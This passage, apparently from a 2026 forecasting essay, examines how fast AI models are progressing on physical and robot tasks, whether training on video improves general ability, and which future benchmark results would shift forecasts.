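Human time is also a poor guide to how hard a physical task is. A person can fold a towel in a few seconds, but in *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) four leading models succeeded on only 28% to 41% of simulated cloth tasks. The two best models averaged 81% across all tasks, against 52% for two slightly weaker ones, but the gap was only 3 points on cloth, compared with at least 35 on assembly. *ManiLadder* (2026) similarly found that contact, coordination, strict tolerances and hidden objects, as well as length, make robot tasks harder. A time horizon for robots would average over all of this, so a robot with a ten-minute horizon could still fail to fold a towel.

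Speed also matters more in physical tasks than in spreadsheet work, because objects keep moving while a model computes. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tests robots on tasks with deadlines. Human operators scored 85.4% at real-time speed, while automated methods struggled to finish the tasks at all. One task, catching a falling ruler, allows about a quarter of a second. Faster computing would help here even if the models learned nothing new.

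*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a trend in robotics. It tested nine general-purpose models, which controlled a real two-armed robot by specifying positions for its grippers. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each attempt allowed 40 actions, and models earned credit for every stage they completed. The best average score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, reaching 48.4%.

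That figure measures something different from METR's software trend, though it looks faster. It tracks a score that can't pass 100%, whereas METR's time horizon has no ceiling. The score can double only about once more, and it would reach 100% within two months if the trend continued. The robot trend also rests on a handful of record-setting models over three months, and most of the credit was for partial progress. In 180 attempts at standing two bottles upright, the robot never managed both.

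Still, the best results improved substantially in under two months. The best rate rose from 12 completed stages an hour to 54, and the lowest cost per stage fell from $2.36 to $0.38, although no single model was both the fastest and the cheapest.

*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) argues that robotics is roughly where computer use was two years ago, and that the same training methods will work if developers represent physical interfaces in software. Some evidence supports this. METR cites the finding that more than 75% of a sample of failures on the original OSWorld involved inaccurate mouse clicks, a problem that agents have since largely overcome. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model that had practised only in simulation succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts on a real robot, compared with none for the model it started from.

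The analogy is weakest where simulation is least accurate. A simulated towel only approximates a real one, whereas a practice copy of a spreadsheet program is the same software as the original. Leet and colleagues say that simulation may miss sagging arms, drifting calibration and misleading camera angles. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that leading models failed all of its test tasks even though these were simulated, so realism isn't the only obstacle.

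### What reliability and hardware add

A robot that drops every second jar is useless, so a 50% horizon says little about when anyone would buy one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this point about AI agents in general. METR's average slope gives a sense of the distance. At a success rate p, the horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of

2^(ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6)

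An AI's time horizon at 80% reliability is about 5 times shorter than at 50%, and at 99% it is about 200 times shorter. A 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore corresponds to a 99% horizon of under five minutes. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours about two and a half years after the 50% horizon did. These 99% figures extrapolate well beyond the data, since METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more short tasks.

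Physical work often needs that kind of reliability. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that warehouse robots that pick and move items succeed more than 99% of the time. On a set of "Olympic" household tasks, such as using a key, the company Physical Intelligence averaged about 52%. Closing the gap on real hardware is slow because robots can't undo their mistakes. In tests by Leet and colleagues, one model squeezed a pen lid and it shot out of reach. They report that another team stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on real robot arms after 33 attempts because its commands had damaged the equipment.

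Hardware also sets limits. The creator of the Olympic tasks, interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, says touch sensors are far behind cameras, more expensive and more delicate. Rivière and Denain put the battery life of the best four-legged robots at two hours. In Leet and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon took so long to think that the arms sometimes overheated from holding their position. A developer can copy a finished model onto a million computers in days, but using it in a million robots requires building them first.

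Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. This is less of a limitation than it sounds, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and few people mind how long the laundry takes if it is done while they are out.

They think the main bottleneck is transfer to new objects and places. That is the best reason to give video some weight in a robotics forecast, because human video helped most in unfamiliar surroundings in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Video helps much less with touch and does not improve batteries.

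General-purpose models now compete with robots trained on human video. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on the simulated RoboDojo tasks, more than any of the 40 published robot systems. Ma and colleagues' model, which was trained on 50,000 hours of human video, succeeded in 14.2%. But on precision tasks, Astra succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with almost 17% for the best published system.

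The two approaches also combine well. When *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) paired Astra with a specialised robot model, the specialised model supplied 85.6% of the movement steps and Astra corrected or replaced the rest. Video-trained models could end up in that supporting role, where they would be useful but would not determine when new capabilities arrive.

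This evidence justifies somewhat earlier forecast dates for robots that handle light, rigid objects in unfamiliar rooms, but little change for work that involves cloth or depends on force or quick reactions.

### The dispute over general ability

Several prominent researchers think language models lack something that only a model of the physical world can supply. ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) describes some who have started companies to build one. Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs. Louis Castricato, who thought the fundamental research on language models was over, gave up a doctorate on them to start a company that builds interactive game worlds. LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs.

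LeCun makes the strongest claim, that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, September 2026). He thinks that an intelligent agent has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and that a model doesn't learn to do this by predicting the next word. If he is right, progress on language benchmarks will stall at some point, and general ability will require training on video.

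The opposing view is that text and reinforcement learning will be enough. Sutskever argues that a language model already learns a world model. A model can also learn about the consequences of its actions through practice, without watching anything, as when it writes a program, runs it and reads the error message. The main question is whether that kind of learning extends to things that are hard to describe or to score automatically.

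Language models have done better at physical tasks in 2026 than their critics expected. In June, Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University told the Associated Press that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. By October, five of the models that Leet and colleagues tested were stacking bowls with a real robot in at least 70% of attempts. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so the models had to pinch one thin wall, and the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether or not it had caught anything. The stronger models learned to check their grip by lifting, which involves predicting the consequences of an action, though slowly.

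But these models process images as well as text, and they may have trained on a great deal of video. Frontier developers don't publish their data mixtures, so LeCun's side could credit the success with the bowls to visual training, and the other side could credit it to language and practice. Google has the best access to YouTube, which an outside analyst calls the backbone of Gemini's video training data, yet Gemini 4 Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by only 0.13 points in the robot tests. This hints that video isn't decisive, but the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show more than that.

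Controlled experiments are better evidence, though they are small. Replacing images with blanks barely changed general language scores, and continued training on video didn't help with common-sense puzzles. The lasting gains were on written tasks about position and routes. These results don't refute LeCun, since the models were tiny by current standards and mostly weren't trained to predict their visual input. But nobody has yet shown a general gain from video that forecasters could quantify, so forecasts of general reasoning should stay about where they were.

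METR points out that the date of full automation probably depends on the last skills to be automated. If those turn out to be physical, forecasts of when AI could do nearly all work depend more on progress in robotics than on another year of gains in programming.

### Why falling loss doesn't give a date

Forecasting the date of a capability from a scaling law requires assumptions about how fast compute will grow and how low the loss must be for the capability to appear. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−0.1, where C is compute, and compute grows fivefold a year. The removable loss then falls by about 15% a year. If robots could open jars reliably once the removable loss had halved, they would be able to do so in about 4.3 years.

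Nobody knows what level of loss corresponds to being able to open jars, and the forecast depends on it. If the threshold were 60% of today's removable loss, the date would be 3.2 years away. At 40%, it would be 5.7 years away. A modest error in the threshold moves the forecast by two and a half years, even though the curve is exact.

There may also be no such threshold. In Minecraft, the smallest model was the best at crafting even though it was the worst at predicting human actions. With the Tencent models, images made captions much easier to predict but did little to improve results on general language tests. EgoScale's loss did track robot performance, but across only five models. To predict when a capability will arrive, forecasters need repeated measurements of the capability itself, as METR has for software.

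### Results that should change a forecast

The thresholds below are judgement calls, set far enough from current results that noise alone is unlikely to cross them.

| Result to watch | Move the forecast earlier | Leave it, or move it later |
|---|---|---|
| Text needed to reach a given text loss when unlabelled video is added, at equal total compute | Half as much text, which would add ten months to the reserve | A saving of less than 10%, worth under seven weeks |
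| Written questions about change, after training on ordered or shuffled frames | Ordered frames ahead by 5 points in each of three training runs | Ordered frames ahead by less than 1 point on average |
| Tasks fully completed in *OSWorld 2.0* | 50% before February 2027 | Under 40% in August 2027 |
| An agent trained mainly on screen recordings, in *OSWorld 2.0* | Within 5 points of the best screenshot agent | Less than half the best agent's score |
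| Cloth tasks in *RoboUniverse-10K* | 70% | Under 45% when the average over all tasks passes 90% |
| Robot tasks left out of training, after ten times as much human video as Ma and colleagues used | From 1.5% to at least 20% | Under 5% |
| A household task in ten homes that the robot has never been in | No failures in 300 attempts | Success below 90% |

Each row affects only one kind of forecast. The text result would change the predicted date of a data shortage, and the frame-order result would change expectations about general reasoning. The *OSWorld 2.0* completion rate measures progress in computer use, whatever its cause, and the best agents would reach 50% around February 2027 if the horizon keeps doubling every four months. Only the row below it tests whether video training caused that progress. Standard Intelligence could supply that result by publishing a score for one of its models.

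The household test needs 300 attempts because a robot with a 1% failure rate has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure, but only about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300. Most real-robot results so far come from ten or twenty attempts at each task.

A frontier developer could settle more than any of these by training two large models with the same compute, one with video and one without, and publishing both sets of scores. A 5-point lead for the video model on written reasoning tests would be the first good reason to forecast an earlier date for general ability. If the video model led only on robot tasks, that would support earlier dates for robotics without changing the rest of the forecast.
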